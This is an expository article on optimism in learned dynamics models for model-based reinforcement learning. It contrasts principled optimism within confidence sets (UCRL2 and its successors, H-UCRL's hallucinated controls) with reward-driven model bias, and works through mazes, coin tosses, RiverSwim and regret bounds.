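# Principled and self-serving optimism in learned dynamics models

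## What it means for a learned model to be optimistic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, a function that predicts what will follow from each action, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. The predictions can make the environment look more or less rewarding than it is, and a model is optimistic when they make it look more rewarding. Some algorithms make the model optimistic on purpose so that the agent will try actions it has not yet tried. In others, the optimism is a by-product of how training adjusts the model.

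### Acting, fitting and planning

The basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning has changed little since Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) surveyed the field in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the aim of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The same action in the same state can have different results. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. When it later takes action 2 in state 65 again, it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The probabilities of these outcomes stay fixed. The environment's dynamics are the function p(s'|s,a), the probability of the next state s' given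 the current state s and the action a.

The agent does not know this function. It can try to learn a good policy without it, which is the model-free approach, or it can estimate the function from experience and work out a policy from the estimate. The estimate is a dynamics model, or world model. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, set out the loop that Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents, shares with its relatives:

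1. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it got.
2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the stored record.
3. The model generates imagined trajectories, and the agent improves its policy on those.

The cycle then repeats with the new policy. The third step varies. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agents that simulate candidate action sequences and search among them from agents that train a policy inside the model. The trained policy can then react without a new search.

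In this loop the model learns from real data, but the policy learns only from the model. That makes some model errors much more harmful than others. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that inaccuracies in a learned model are a particular problem when the model is used inside an optimisation process. Planning searches for whatever has the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find errors that inflate the prediction.

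### Predicted return and true return

To say how optimistic a model is, one needs a number that depends on both the model and the policy. That number is the return, J(p, π), the expected total reward of policy π when the environment behaves as model p says:

J(p, π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t = 0 to T − 1 of an episode. The expectation averages over the starting state, any randomness in the policy and the transitions that p generates. Many authors use infinitely long episodes and discount later rewards, which changes nothing essential here. A model p is optimistic about a policy π when J(p, π) > J(p⋆, π), where p⋆ is the true dynamics.

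*RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models with human feedback, gives the example of an agent in a maze whose world model lets it teleport through walls. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 20, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 12 steps. The open path takes 10 steps, so its true return is 10. The straight line through the wall would take 2 steps, so the faulty model gives it a return of 18, and the planner chooses it. In the real maze, the agent bumps against the wall until time runs out, for a return of −12. The model is exactly right about the open path but overestimates the straight line by 30. A model can therefore be accurate almost everywhere and still be badly optimistic about the policy the planner chooses.

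The theoretical literature often uses the word in a stricter sense. In *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (2019), for instance, an algorithm is optimistic if its estimate of every state's value is at least what the best possible policy would truly earn from there. For a whole episode, the matching condition is that the highest return available in the model is at least J(p⋆, π⋆), where π⋆ is the truly best policy. If that holds, and the agent follows the policy π that the model ranks first, then

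J(p, π) ≥ J(p⋆, π⋆) ≥ J(p⋆, π),

so the model does not underestimate the policy the agent follows. The converse fails. Suppose two routes are truly worth 1 and 2, and a model values them at 1.5 and 0.5. The agent takes the first route, and the model is optimistic about it, since 1.5 exceeds 1. But 1.5 falls short of the 2 on offer elsewhere, so the model is not optimistic in the theorists' sense, and its optimism does the agent no good at all.

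### Ignorance and chance

How optimistic a model can reasonably be depends on why the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a coin pays the agent 1 unit whenever it lands heads, and the agent has never seen this coin before. The agent does not know the coin's bias. This ignorance about the environment is called epistemic uncertainty, and the agent can reduce it by gathering more data. Even if the agent knew the bias exactly, it could not foresee how the next toss would land. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more data would not reduce it because it comes from chance in the environment itself.

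More tosses reduce the uncertainty about the coin's bias but not the randomness of the next toss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that for this kind of problem, the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. If the coin is fair, the typical error is 0.25 after 4 tosses, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000, while the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5.

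Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the same reducible/irreducible test but warn that the distinction is not sharp, because it depends on what the learner can observe. An extra measurement can make a seemingly random outcome predictable. They treat the coin flip as unpredictable for everyone except Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle.

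After three heads in four tosses, an estimate of 0.9 for the probability of heads is high but still consistent with the data. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, that estimate is no longer plausible, so optimism about a coin's bias becomes more constrained as data accumulate. More data don't constrain optimism about luck in this way, because the next toss may still come up heads. But a model that always predicted heads for this coin would be wrong about half the time.

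A common way for an agent to measure its ignorance is to train several models on the same data and see where their predictions differ. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which agreement indicates that the models approximate the environment well at that point, provided they have the capacity to represent it, and disagreement indicates a gap in the data.

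### Why an agent might assume the best

An agent that always takes the action its learned model rates highest may never discover a better one, because its choices also determine what it learns. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a very simple example with one state and two actions, where left always gives a reward of 0.1 and right always gives 1. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both and breaks ties at random. Half the time it goes left first, its estimate for left rises above 0, and it never goes right. Suppose instead that both estimates start at 2, a value chosen for illustration that is higher than either reward. If the agent goes left first, it receives 0.1 and lowers its estimate for left, so right now looks better. It then tries right, receives 1, and keeps going right. Both initial estimates were too high, but each led the agent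 to try the action and correct the estimate.

The case for optimism is that an agent tries the actions its model overrates and so discovers the error. When the model underrates an action, the agent avoids it and collects no data to correct the estimate.

Noise makes the trap harder to avoid. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) recall the classic example in which an agent samples each action once, the best one returns 0 and another returns 1, and the agent never tries the best one again. If the two actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, this happens in 5% of runs (0.1 × 0.5), and the agent then loses an average of 0.4 units per step forever. The standard measure of such losses is regret, the total reward lost so far compared with always following the best policy. Here expected regret grows in proportion to time.

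The main result in Slivkins and colleagues explains when a greedy agent can get stuck on an inferior action. They define a decoy as an alternative model of the rewards that the agent cannot rule out in advance. The action the decoy ranks best is actually inferior, but the decoy predicts that action's reward exactly, so an agent that settles on it sees no evidence against it. For any finite set of candidate models, they prove that if a decoy exists, then after one initial sample of each action the greedy agent has some positive probability of staying stuck on it forever. If no decoy exists, the greedy agent does fine. The probability of getting stuck may be very small, and they also find realistic settings in which greedy choice works well, mostly where circumstances vary enough that the agent explores without trying to. A stuck agent's model need not be optimistic, since J(p, π) equals J(p⋆,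 π) for the policy it follows. As Mete and colleagues point out, control theorists had already shown in 1979 that repeatedly fitting a model and planning in it can get stuck in the same way.

The remedy is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to ad hoc techniques of the early 1990s, though statisticians were using confidence bounds for the purpose by 1985. The survey distinguishes two versions. Optimistic initialisation assumes that whatever the agent has not visited yields the best possible outcome, as in the example with the 2s. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the agent may still stop trying a good action after bad luck, though a designer can make this risk as small as desired by starting with stronger optimism. The other version gives each action an upper confidence bound, the largest value that is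 statistically plausible, and takes the action with the highest bound. For the coin, the bound would be the estimated bias plus a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. An action with a mediocre record and few trials can then outrank one with a better record and many trials, until further trials lower its bound.

### Two kinds of optimism

Principled optimism means choosing a favourable model from those the data still allow, and this limit tightens as data accumulate. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) quotes Osband and Van Roy's description of this approach, in which the agent uses an "optimistically biased while statistically plausible" estimate of future value. Statistical plausibility is the key condition, and algorithms usually enforce it with a confidence set, a collection of models built to contain the true one with high probability.

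Optimism can also enter a model in a different way. Training can increase J(p, π) by changing the policy, which is its purpose, or by changing the model. In the maze, raising the modelled probability that the agent passes through the wall raises the predicted return of the straight line, but changes neither the agent's behaviour nor the real wall. The reward gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the predicted return. If it reaches those parameters during training, the model will tend to drift towards predicting more reward.

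Self-serving optimism is a favourable error that arises because training adjusted the model's parameters to raise predicted reward, with no limit tied to what is unknown. This report uses the term to describe a mechanism, without implying a motive. The requirement to fit the data may well limit the drift, but how much it does so depends on the relative weights in the training objective, and not necessarily on how much of the wall the agent has seen.

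*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that also optimising the dynamics and reward models for reward encourages them to become positively biased. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained a model and a policy on one shared objective and showed that, in stochastic environments, the best model by that objective favours high-return trajectories over the true ones. With the original reward, this model overestimates the true return. They correct for this by changing the reward to penalise transitions that are improbable in the real environment. They also suggest that the optimism itself may speed up learning, so a bias of this origin is not always accidental or harmful.

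A model can also overestimate reward when it was trained only to predict, with no gradient pushing it towards higher reward. In model exploitation, a policy takes advantage of errors in such a model, and the planner that heads for the wall may be doing this. Measuring the agent's uncertainty is not always a safeguard. Berger and colleagues studied the type of model that Dreamer uses on four simulated control tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors to measure epistemic uncertainty. Imagined trajectories tended to drift back towards familiar regions, where the ensemble agreed, even as they diverged from what the environment would have done. Where the familiar regions were also rewarding, the model overestimated returns, although it had been trained only to predict rewards.

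Some methods combine features of both kinds of optimism. Mete and colleagues deliberately apply a reward gradient to the model to encourage exploration, and the theory they build on requires the weight of that term to shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Their method shows that the origin of the bias is not enough to distinguish principled from self-serving optimism. Acting on an inflated prediction should give the agent the experience to correct it, whatever its origin, but the next round of training may put the same error back. Since both kinds of optimism leave the agent with a model that predicts more reward than the environment will deliver, an account of the difference must explain what makes one of them temporary.

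## Optimism within a confidence set: UCRL2

UCRL2 is an algorithm for environments small enough that an agent can count what happens in every state, and it offers a clear explanation of why optimism can be temporary. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) built it around a confidence set and proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses while its model is still too favourable.

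The environment has S states and A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It never resets, so the long-run average reward per step replaces the return J(p, π) as the measure of performance. The best average that any policy can achieve in the true environment is ρ⋆. After T steps, the regret is Tρ⋆ minus the total reward the agent has collected. At the start, the agent knows the states and actions but neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities.

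### Counts and intervals

For each state s and action a, the agent records N(s,a), the number of times it has tried a in s, along with the total reward it received and how often each next state followed. Dividing by N(s,a) gives an estimated mean reward r̂(s,a) and an estimated distribution over next states p̂(·|s,a). A model with mean rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ belongs to the confidence set at step t if, for every state and action,

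|r̃(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ √( 7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N(s,a) )

‖p̃(·|s,a) − p̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ √( 14 S log(2At/δ) / N(s,a) )

An untried action counts as N = 1. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no next state in common. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.

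Both limits shrink as 1/√N, like the margin for the coin. The other factors make the limits hold for all actions and all times together. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of N rewards strays far from its true mean, and a similar inequality covers distributions over S outcomes. Jaksch and colleagues keep the chance of failure for any one action and count on the order of δ/(SAt⁷). The exponent 7 becomes the factor 7 in the first formula and, doubled, the 14 in the second. Summing over all counts, states and actions gives a chance below δ/(15t⁶) that the true model lies outside the set at step t. The second formula includes the factor S because its inequality has to cover all 2^S subsets of the next states.

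These limits are wide. With 6 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the transition limit at step 10,000 is above 2 for any action the agent has tried fewer than 286 times, so it excludes nothing. After 1,000 tries it is still 1.07.

The logarithms contain t, so the limits for an action the agent neglects slowly widen again, and the agent may then retry it. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that some retrying is unavoidable, because consistent learners, roughly those that do well in every environment of the class, must explore inferior regions logarithmically often.

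### Choosing the model and the policy together

The usual way to plan in a known model is value iteration. It gives every state a value of 0, then repeatedly replaces each value with the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. After i rounds, the value uᵢ(s) is the most reward an agent could expect to collect in i steps from s. UCRL2 uses extended value iteration, which adds a second maximisation, over models:

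uᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ { r̃(s,a) + maxₚ Σ p(s') uᵢ(s') }

Here r̃(s,a) is the top of the reward interval, the sum runs over next states s', and p ranges over all distributions within the allowed distance d(s,a) of p̂(·|s,a). *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the values inside the intervals as fictitious actions. In this enlarged problem, the planner chooses what the agent does and, within limits, what happens next. It can make these choices one at a time because the limits apply to each state and action separately. The solution contains both a policy and the model in which that policy looks best.

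The inner maximisation has a simple solution, which Jaksch and colleagues take from Strehl and Littman. Suppose an action has led to three next states with estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the current values of those states are 10, 6 and 0. The expected value is 5. If the allowed distance d is 0.4, the procedure adds half of it, 0.2, to the probability of the best state and subtracts 0.2 from that of the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the expected value rises to 7. If d is 0.8, the best state gains 0.4. The worst state's probability is only 0.3, so the other 0.1 comes from the middle state, and the expected value is 8.4. As d shrinks towards 0, the expected value returns to 5.

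This step changes the model in a direction that raises predicted reward, which is also what a reward gradient does. But d(s,a) limits how far the model can move, and the favourable probabilities never enter the counts. The next time UCRL2 plans, it computes p̂ from the record alone and adds only as much optimism as the new counts permit. In the maze described earlier, an agent that keeps bumping into the wall would keep its estimated probability of passing through at 0, and the most that planning could add, d/2, would fall with further bumps. (Other methods replace the hard limit with a penalty for straying from the data.)

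Planning stops when the values of all states grow by the same amount per round, to within 1/√t. The chosen policy's predicted average reward, ρ̃, is then at most 1/√t below the highest that any model in the set allows.

The agent follows this policy until the count for some state and action has doubled since the last planning. If the agent had never tried the action in that state, a single use is enough. Jaksch and colleagues call the time between two plannings an episode, but "phase" is less confusing because nothing in the environment restarts. The number of phases up to step T is at most SA log₂(8T/SA). With 6 states and 2 actions, UCRL2 plans at most 232 times in a million steps. Planning more often would keep the model more up to date, but each change of policy can also lose reward, because the agent may be in a bad starting state for the new policy. Waiting for a count to double keeps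 these changes rare, while no count the policy is based on is out of date by more than a factor of two.

### Why the optimism is temporary

The planner looks for the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted average reward. If the true model is in the confidence set, then the true model with its best policy is one of the candidates, so ρ̃ is at least ρ⋆ minus the planning tolerance of 1/√t.

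The agent does not know ρ⋆, so it can't calculate its regret directly. But if ρ̃ is at least ρ⋆, the regret is at most the reward predicted for the policy the agent is following minus the reward the agent actually collects.

The gap between prediction and outcome depends on the model's errors in a precise way. The relation is easiest to see for an episode of fixed length with known rewards. Let Vₜ(s) be the total reward that model p predicts from step t onwards if the agent is in state s and follows policy π. Then

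J(p, π) − J(p⋆, π) = E⋆[ Σₜ Σ ( p(s'|sₜ,aₜ) − p⋆(s'|sₜ,aₜ) ) Vₜ₊₁(s') ]

where the inner sum runs over next states s', and E⋆ averages over the paths that π produces in the true environment. To derive this, follow the prediction along a real path. At step t the model predicts Vₜ(sₜ), which is the immediate reward plus the average of Vₜ₊₁ over next states, weighted by p. The agent then lands in a real next state, so the average it actually gets is weighted by p⋆. The inner sum is the difference between those two averages. Adding it up over the whole path gives the total gap, because the intermediate predictions cancel.

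We can check this in the maze, where the faulty model overestimated the return of the straight line by 30. Suppose the wall is directly in front of the agent, so the first of the two predicted steps goes through it. In reality, the agent bumps into the wall 12 times. At each of the first ten bumps, the model puts the agent beyond the wall, where its predicted return is 1 higher than in front of it because the goal is one step closer. After the eleventh bump, only one step is left, which is enough to reach the goal from beyond the wall but not from in front of it, so the difference is 20. The twelfth bump adds nothing because the episode is over. The total is 10 × 1 + 20 = 30.

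Errors in other parts of the maze, however large, add nothing to this sum because the agent never goes there. The errors that make the prediction too high are in places the agent visits, so it collects the data needed to correct them.

The identity holds for any model, including a pessimistic one. But for the stuck greedy agents described earlier, the gap can be zero while the regret keeps growing. A small gap means small regret only when the predicted return is at least the best true return.

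For UCRL2, the values from extended value iteration replace V in the same sum. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) writes the loss in each phase as an error in the rewards plus an error in the transitions, both multiplied by the number of visits, with the transition error also weighted by the value of the next states. Luck also contributes, since the agent may land in worse states than average, but its effect tends to cancel out over time.

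It remains to add up the errors. As long as the true model is in the set, the optimistic and the true distributions are both within d(s,a) of the estimate, so they are at most 2d(s,a) apart. Since d shrinks as 1/√N, the errors for an action the agent tries N times add up to something proportional to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N,

which is roughly 2√N. For 10,000 tries the sum is about 199. If the error never shrank, it would be 10,000. UCRL2 updates its counts only between phases, which raises the constant from 2 to √2 + 1, or about 2.41. The total over all states and actions is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly among them, and even then it is at most 2.41 × √(SAT). The accumulated error can go on growing, but the error per step tends to zero.

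### The diameter and the regret bound

Each transition error is multiplied by a difference in value between states, so small errors could still be expensive if one state were worth vastly more than another. The diameter D rules this out. It is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest:

D = max over s ≠ s' of min over π of E[ steps from s to s' under π ]

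In extended value iteration, the values of any two states differ by at most D. An agent in the lower-valued state could reach the other in at most D steps on average, and since the reward per step is at most 1, it would miss at most D units of reward on the way. The planner can use this route because the true transitions are among those it may choose. Only differences in value matter, so one can shift the values to lie between −D/2 and D/2.

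An error of at most 2d times a value of at most D/2 gives D × d, and d contains a factor √S. Multiplying by the sum over visits gives D × √S × √(SAT), or DS√(AT). With the constants and logarithms included, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret after T steps ≤ 34 · DS√( AT log(T/δ) )

for any starting state and any T above 1. The bound already covers luck and the occasions when the true model falls outside the set. If the best policy's average reward exceeds the next best by a gap g, they also show that expected regret grows only logarithmically in T, with a leading term proportional to D²S²A log(T)/g.

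No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Given at least 10 states and 10 actions, and large enough D and T, Jaksch and colleagues construct an environment in which expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). About half the states give a reward of 0 and half give a reward of 1, and almost every relevant action leads from a 0-reward state to a 1-reward state with the same probability. One action has a slightly higher probability, and the agent loses reward until it can identify that action. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in T, but they differ by a factor of about √(DS).

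The guarantee is a weak practical forecast. RiverSwim is a standard test in which the states form a chain and the agent must swim against a current to reach the largest reward. With 6 states and 2 actions, its diameter D is 14.72. For an average regret of 0.1 per step and δ = 0.05, the formula of Jaksch and colleagues requires about 100 billion steps. Part of the slack comes from D itself. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) notes that the walking argument leaves out the reward the agent collects on the way to the better state.

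A finite diameter means that the agent can reach every state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake. UCRL2 fails if some states are unreachable. Suppose the list of states includes one that no policy can reach. The agent has no data from that state, so in the most favourable model it can stay there forever and collect a reward of 1 at every step. That model also includes a small probability of getting there from any other state, so the agent would eventually arrive and its long-run average reward would be 1 under any policy. Each failed attempt lowers the allowed probability but leaves the predicted average at 1. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that UCRL2 does not find the best policy in this case. They suggest giving probability 0 to every transition the agent has not yet observed and exploring more between phases, which can add a large fixed amount of regret.

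The environment must also stay the same. After a change, the old counts would keep the confidence intervals narrow around an outdated estimate, and the true model could fall outside the set. When the number of changes is known, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 after increasingly long periods. Their bound then grows as T^(2/3), which is faster than √T, but the average loss per step still approaches zero.

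### Tightening the intervals

A decade after UCRL2, Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, described it and its variants as still mostly theoretical. In experiments, the agents took a long time to learn much, even in simple environments. The paper attributes this to conservative confidence intervals, which are wide so that they are more likely to include the truth. In an optimistic algorithm, wide intervals make the agent less cautious. They allow more favourable models, so the agent spends longer testing possibilities that the data have already made implausible.

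Much of the excess comes from transitions that have never occurred. UCRL2 limits only the total distance between distributions, so the planner can put the whole allowance on one next state, even if the agent has never seen that transition. UCRL2B, the version that Fruit and colleagues analyse, limits each transition probability separately:

|p̃(s'|s,a) − p̂(s'|s,a)| ≤ 2√( p̂(1 − p̂) L / N ) + 6L / N, with L = ln(6SAN/δ)

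The expression p̂(1 − p̂) is the estimated variance. It is largest for a transition that occurs half the time and zero for one that has never occurred. When it is zero, only the second term remains, which shrinks roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N. With 6 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 tries by step 100,000, UCRL2 can still give a never-observed transition a probability of 0.18, while UCRL2B allows only 0.01. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses similar intervals and describes the same difference as √(S/N) versus 1/N.

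Fruit and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(DΓSAT) for UCRL2B, where Γ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. Γ stays small in a chain like RiverSwim, however long, because the agent can only stay put or move to a neighbouring state.

UCRL3, by Bourel and colleagues, further tightens the limits on each transition probability, using inequalities designed to hold at all times at once. It also restricts where the planner can move probability. The planner starts with the next states the agent has observed, plus the most valuable state, and adds others only until those left out could make very little difference. The resulting model may be slightly less than fully optimistic, but not by enough to lose the regret guarantee. Their analysis replaces much of the dependence on D with a local diameter, the time needed to travel between the possible next states of a single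 state.

The paper compares the leading factors in the regret bounds for RiverSwim. The figures below leave out constants and the growth with T that the bounds share. UCRL2B's bound has an additional logarithmic factor, which Bourel and colleagues evaluate at T = 100.

| States | Diameter | Largest local diameter | UCRL2 | UCRL2B | UCRL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.72 | 6.66 | 124.9 | 38.6 | 30.0 |
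| 20 | 61.39 | 6.67 | 1,736.3 | 148.5 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 328.06 | 6.67 | 46,394 | 775.3 | 407.6 |

RiverSwim suits this comparison because its diameter grows with the length of the chain while the local diameter hardly changes. In the environment that Jaksch and colleagues used for their lower bound, the two diameters are the same and the advantage disappears. Bourel and colleagues also tested the algorithms on RiverSwim with 6 and 25 states, two grid worlds with 20 and 55 states, and a randomly generated environment with 100 states. UCRL3 had the lowest regret throughout, and its initial period of poor performance was about a tenth as long as UCRL2's. In earlier experiments, a method based on random sampling had beaten UCRL2, which raised the question of whether optimism itself was to blame. The UCRL3 results suggest that the width of the intervals was a large part of the problem, though Bourel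 and colleagues don't claim that optimistic methods are the best.

Narrower intervals reduce the model's errors, but regret also depends on the values that multiply them. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, work on the values instead. They use the agent's experience to estimate how much better it is to start in one state than in another, and they exclude models that imply implausible differences. They conclude that the choice of confidence set then matters surprisingly little. Their regret bound is of order √(HSAT), where H is the largest true difference in long-run value between two states and never exceeds D. This matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, and they present their algorithm as the first to do so with a manageable amount of computation and no advance knowledge of H. (Tossou and colleagues had already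 claimed √(DSAT) in 2019, but Boone and Zhang leave that result out of their comparison of algorithms.)

The achievement is mainly theoretical so far. The bound has a second term that grows as T^(9/20), only slightly more slowly than √T, and depends much more strongly on the number of states and actions. With 6 states, 2 actions and a value difference of 10, this term is larger than the first until T reaches about 10⁴⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms.

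## Optimism in continuous control: hallucinated actions

UCRL2 keeps a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible for most robots. The state of an arm with seven joints is at least 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Splitting the range of each number into just 10 parts would give 10¹⁴ states, and the agent would almost never see the same one twice. It has to generalise from states it has visited to nearby ones. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) adapts the principle behind UCRL2 to such problems in an algorithm called H-UCRL, for hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning.

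### Why the search is intractable

In this setting, the next state is f(s,a) + ω, where f is a fixed but unknown function and ω is random noise. The agent's model gives a best estimate of f, written μ(s,a), and an epistemic uncertainty Σ(s,a), which is a standard deviation when the state is a single number. The confidence set contains every function f̃ that stays within β standard deviations of μ in each component of the state, for all states and actions. An optimistic agent looks for the function f̃ in this set and the policy π that together give the highest predicted return J(f̃, π). Curi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function, so only the dynamics are uncertain.

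UCRL2 can do this search one state and action at a time because it has a finite list of next states to rank by value. A continuous space has no such list. Each candidate model is a function over infinitely many states and actions, and its predicted return depends on the whole path it generates, so a small change in the first step alters every later state. Curi and colleagues describe the joint search as intractable in general. Standard planners don't solve it because they look for a good policy in a fixed model.

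Most practical agents avoid the problem by planning greedily, which here means choosing the policy with the best return averaged over the plausible models.

### Uncertainty as an extra action

The idea behind H-UCRL is to write every function in the confidence set as

f̃(s,a) = μ(s,a) + β Σ(s,a) η(s,a),

where each component of η lies between −1 and 1. Choosing a model now means choosing η. Since the policy already determines a from s, η is effectively a rule that maps each state to a few bounded numbers, which is also what a policy does. H-UCRL therefore treats η as an extra set of actions. If the state has d components and the robot has m motors, the planner works with m + d controls instead of m. Any planner that can find a greedy policy can now find an optimistic one.

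The agent sends only the m real actions to its motors. Curi and colleagues call the others hallucinated controls, because the planner acts as though it could steer the outcome within the limits of the model's uncertainty. These controls cost nothing in the reward function. They have no effect on the noise ω, so the planner can assume a favourable answer to what it doesn't know but can't assume good luck. (Searching over every possible η would still be intractable. Curi and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider functions that change at a limited rate, which a neural network can represent.)

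In an invented example, a cart sits at position 0 on a track. The agent can push it once, for a penalty of 0.2, and earns 1 if the cart ends up beyond position 1. The model predicts that a push will move the cart to μ = 0.5, with an uncertainty of Σ = 0.4. With β = 2, the planner can choose any predicted position from −0.3 to 1.3. It sets η = 1, which gives a predicted position of 1.3 and a predicted net reward of 0.8. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent pushes.

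Suppose the cart lands near 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. By the usual rule for combining Gaussian estimates, Σ falls to 0.097 after one push. The farthest imagined position is now about 0.69, which gives no reward, so the best prediction for a push is −0.2 and the agent stops pushing. After 100 pushes, Σ would be 0.01 and the limits would be 0.48 and 0.52. Setting η to 1 would then move the predicted position by only 0.02. If the first push had instead taken the cart to 1.2, the estimate would have moved there and the agent would have kept pushing.

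A greedy planner would never have revealed this. Averaging over its uncertainty, it estimates an 11% chance that the cart gets beyond 1. After the 0.2 penalty for pushing, the expected net reward is 0.11 − 0.2 = −0.09, so the planner doesn't push. It would push if the penalty were only 0.05.

### Calibration and the regret bound

The guarantee for H-UCRL depends on the model being calibrated. In this theory, calibration means that there is a sequence of values β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

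|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β σ(s,a)

for every component of the state, every state and action, and every episode at once. Here σ lists the standard deviations in Σ. The condition puts the true function inside the confidence set, as the guarantee for UCRL2 also requires. But it concerns only predictions one step ahead. The planner builds longer optimistic paths by applying the one-step limits repeatedly.

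β sets how many standard deviations the planner's predictions may differ from the best estimate. When β is 0, H-UCRL plans with the best estimate alone. If β is too small, the true function may fall outside the set of plausible models. If it is too large, the agent explores too much, as UCRL2 does with its wide intervals. In practice, the designer adjusts β to balance exploration against immediate reward.

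Gaussian processes can provably satisfy the condition. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. Observing the function at one input reduces the uncertainty there and, to a lesser degree, at similar inputs. If the true function is smooth enough, by a measure the kernel defines, a suitable β can be derived.

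For K episodes of H steps each, Curi and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

(Lβ)^H √( K H³ I )

where I is the largest total of squared uncertainties that the agent could encounter over the K episodes, and L limits how sharply the uncertainty can change from one state to the next. As with UCRL2, the proof relates regret to the model's errors along the path the agent really takes. The factor L is needed because the planner uses the uncertainty at imagined states, while the data come from real ones.

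For a Gaussian process, the information gain limits I. This gain is the most one could learn about f from the observations, and for common kernels it grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. In the cart example, the squared uncertainties before each of the first 100 pushes add up to 0.21, compared with 16 if the uncertainty never fell.

The average regret per episode therefore tends to zero, but the bound gives little indication of how soon. For Gaussian processes it includes the term (log K)^((H + 1)/2). One of the test tasks below has episodes of 400 steps, which makes the power about 200. Ignoring all constants, √K overtakes that term only after more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ episodes. Curi and colleagues accept the exponential factor in exchange for a practical algorithm. An earlier method had a better bound, but nobody could implement it, and it required advance knowledge of how sharply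 the value function can change.

### Neural ensembles instead of Gaussian processes

The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so most of the H-UCRL experiments use an ensemble of five neural networks instead. The average of the networks' predictions serves as μ, and their spread serves as Σ.

This substitution loses both parts of the guarantee. Neural networks are not calibrated in general, so nothing ensures that the confidence set contains the truth. There is also no proof that the total uncertainty I grows slowly enough. If the networks make the same wrong prediction, Σ is too small, and η can't reach possibilities the agent should test. If their predictions still disagree after plenty of data, the agent can remain optimistic when its uncertainty is no longer justified.

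Curi and colleagues point out that one can recalibrate a network's uncertainties, for example by widening its intervals until they contain the right share of held-out observations. This helps where such observations exist, but an exploring agent relies most on its uncertainty in places it hasn't been, where the correction is itself a guess. Berger and colleagues found that an ensemble's members can agree while their predicted path departs from reality, which suggests that this is a risk in practice.

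### Experiments with action penalties

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and with Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, which picks one of the five networks at random for each episode and plans with that network alone. They used simulated robot tasks and subtracted ρ times a penalty for large actions from the reward for reaching good states. Raising ρ penalizes exploring by random movement more heavily.

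In the first task, a pendulum starts out hanging straight down, and the agent earns a reward only when the pendulum is nearly upright and moving slowly. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that makes small movements scores less. With ρ = 0, all three methods learned to swing the pendulum up, because random movement was enough to find the reward. With ρ = 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only in some runs, and with ρ = 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The pattern was the same for Gaussian processes and ensembles. In a similar task, with a pole on a moving cart and ρ = 0.2, H-UCRL found the swing-up after the fifth episode, while Thompson sampling found it in only one run, after the thirty-fifth.

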